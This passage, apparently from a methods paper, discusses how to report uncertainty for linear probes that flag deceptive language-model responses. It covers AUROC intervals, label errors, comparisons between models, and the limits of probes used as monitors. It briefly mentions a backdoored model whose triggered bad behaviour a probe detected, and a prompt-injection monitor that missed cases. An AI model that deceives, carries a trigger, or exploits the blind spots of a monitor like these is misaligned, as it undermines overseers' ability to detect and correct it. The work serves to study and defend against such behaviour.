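The range for label errors comes from two different assumptions. If the errors are random, they have lowered the score, and the true AUROC is about 0.94. If the probe shares the judge's mistakes and scores the mislabelled honest responses just like lies, the true AUROC is about 0.86. Collecting more responses wouldn't narrow this range. Computing one wider interval would require assigning probabilities to the two assumptions, and readers who disagreed with those probabilities couldn't undo the calculation. Keeping the range separate also makes it clear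 that the next step is to audit the labels, not to collect more data.

The minimum detectable AUROC matters little for a score of 0.90, but it matters when the team applies the same procedure elsewhere. For example, if the probe scores 0.53 on white lies with a test set of the same size, the paper should add that this test would usually have failed to detect an AUROC below 0.56 to 0.59.

### Wording for the four kinds of claim

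The same results support different statements depending on the claim. For a single response, the team could fairly write: "The probe flagged this response. If 1% of responses are deceptive, about 23% of such alarms are correct." Given the range of false-positive rates alone, that 23% could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 50%. The team can also run all nine versions, each with its own threshold, and report how many flagged the response. If only five do, the verdict depends largely on the choice of prompt.

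Suppose next that the probe flags 3% of a model's conversations. Correcting for a recall of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1% gives an estimated deception rate of 6.9%. The estimate falls to 0.4% if the false-positive rate is 2.9%, and rises to 9% if it is 0.3%. The paper should therefore say that the model deceived in "between 0.4% and 9% of these conversations, if the error rates from the test set apply to them".

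A claim about representation doesn't need the threshold. The team could write that linear probes "rank deceptive responses above honest ones with a mean AUROC of 0.90 (0.85–0.95), compared with 0.85 (0.80–0.89) for the words alone". To claim that the model represents deception, they would need to resample the same scenarios for both scores and show that the interval for the difference excludes zero. They would also need evidence against other explanations, such as disobedience or role-play. If they haven't intervened on the activations, they should add that they didn't test whether the model uses the information.

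Comparisons between models need the most care. Suppose a second model has a mean AUROC of 0.84 with the same nine prompts. The gap averages 0.06 and has a standard deviation of 0.09 across prompts, which contributes 0.09/√9 = 0.03 to the standard error. Sampling 520 responses from each model contributes about 0.02. The combined standard error is 0.036, and the interval for the gap runs from −0.01 to 0.13. The report should say that the study "did not establish a difference". A gap of 0.10 is well inside the interval, so the report should not claim that the models are equally good at representing deception.

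Even a clear gap in scores might not reflect a difference in the trait. Before comparing groups, psychometricians require measurement invariance, meaning that the same score stands for the same amount of the trait in each group. Raw readings from a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer can't be meaningfully compared, even if both are accurate. Each model has its own activations and writes its own responses, so the team should at least give the text floor and the shuffled-label baseline for each. If the text floor were 0.85 for the first model and 0.70 for the second, the second model's probe would have improved more on its floor despite its lower score.

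### Objections to reporting errors

An AUROC interval of 0.85 to 0.95 describes the agreement between probes derived from a certain kind of prompt and labels produced by a certain procedure. When authors shorten this to "deception", the interval can make a vague concept look well measured, even though nobody has agreed on what deception is. Authors can reduce this risk by printing the labelling rule next to the number and rescoring the responses under a second reasonable definition. If the AUROC is 0.90 when false statements in role-play count as lies and 0.70 when they don't, readers will see that the definition matters more than the sampling error.

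Systematic errors can also be much larger than the errors an interval covers. The mismatch in Apollo's threshold rule changed recall by 23 percentage points, and no list of known systematic errors would have included it. An interval is therefore best read as a minimum for the uncertainty. It can show that a claim lacks support, as in the comparison between two models, but not that the claim is right.

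Intervals also help other researchers find systematic errors. Suppose a second team tests the same model with new prompts and its own labels, and gets an AUROC of 0.78 with a standard error of 0.03. The gap of 0.12 between the two teams' results is about three times the gap's standard error of 0.039, so chance is a poor explanation and the teams should look for a difference in their labels, scenarios or code. If neither team had reported a standard error, they could have attributed the disagreement to chance.

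The complaint about cost is partly justified. Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation along five dimensions and admit that it could be prohibitively expensive for large studies, partly because human judgement is a bottleneck. For a deception probe, the main expense is likely to be having people read transcripts to check labels. An audit of 400 responses at three minutes each takes 20 hours.

The computation is much less demanding. With 306 facts and two framings, nine contrast prompts need 9 × 612 = 5,508 short passes through the model. The test responses need only one pass each, since all nine probes can score the same stored activations. Méloux and colleagues note that resampling also reuses stored activations, and that several useful controls need at most one pass per input. Twenty random versions of a control are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Méloux and colleagues also exempt exploratory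 work, which aims to produce hypotheses. That exemption seems reasonable as long as researchers don't present the hypotheses as findings.

An auditor may not care what a probe measures if it flags the right cases. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to behave badly whenever a trigger appeared. A simple probe, built from the same kind of yes-or-no questions that Haralambiev used, detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. According to the survey, a safety filter needs to detect such cases but doesn't need to explain them.

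A report can be shorter if its readers only want an alarm. It can leave out the causal tests, and it needs the text floor only to show whether a cheaper text classifier would do as well. It should still state the recall and the false-positive rate, with intervals for both, on the kind of transcripts the alarm will monitor. Gao's prompt-injection monitor had a high AUROC but caught nothing at its threshold.

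A report should also state what readers can conclude when the probe doesn't flag a response. Barez and colleagues list judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probes. The invented probe, with a recall of 30%, misses 70% of deceptive responses. If 1% of all responses are deceptive, about 0.7% of the responses it doesn't flag are deceptive too.
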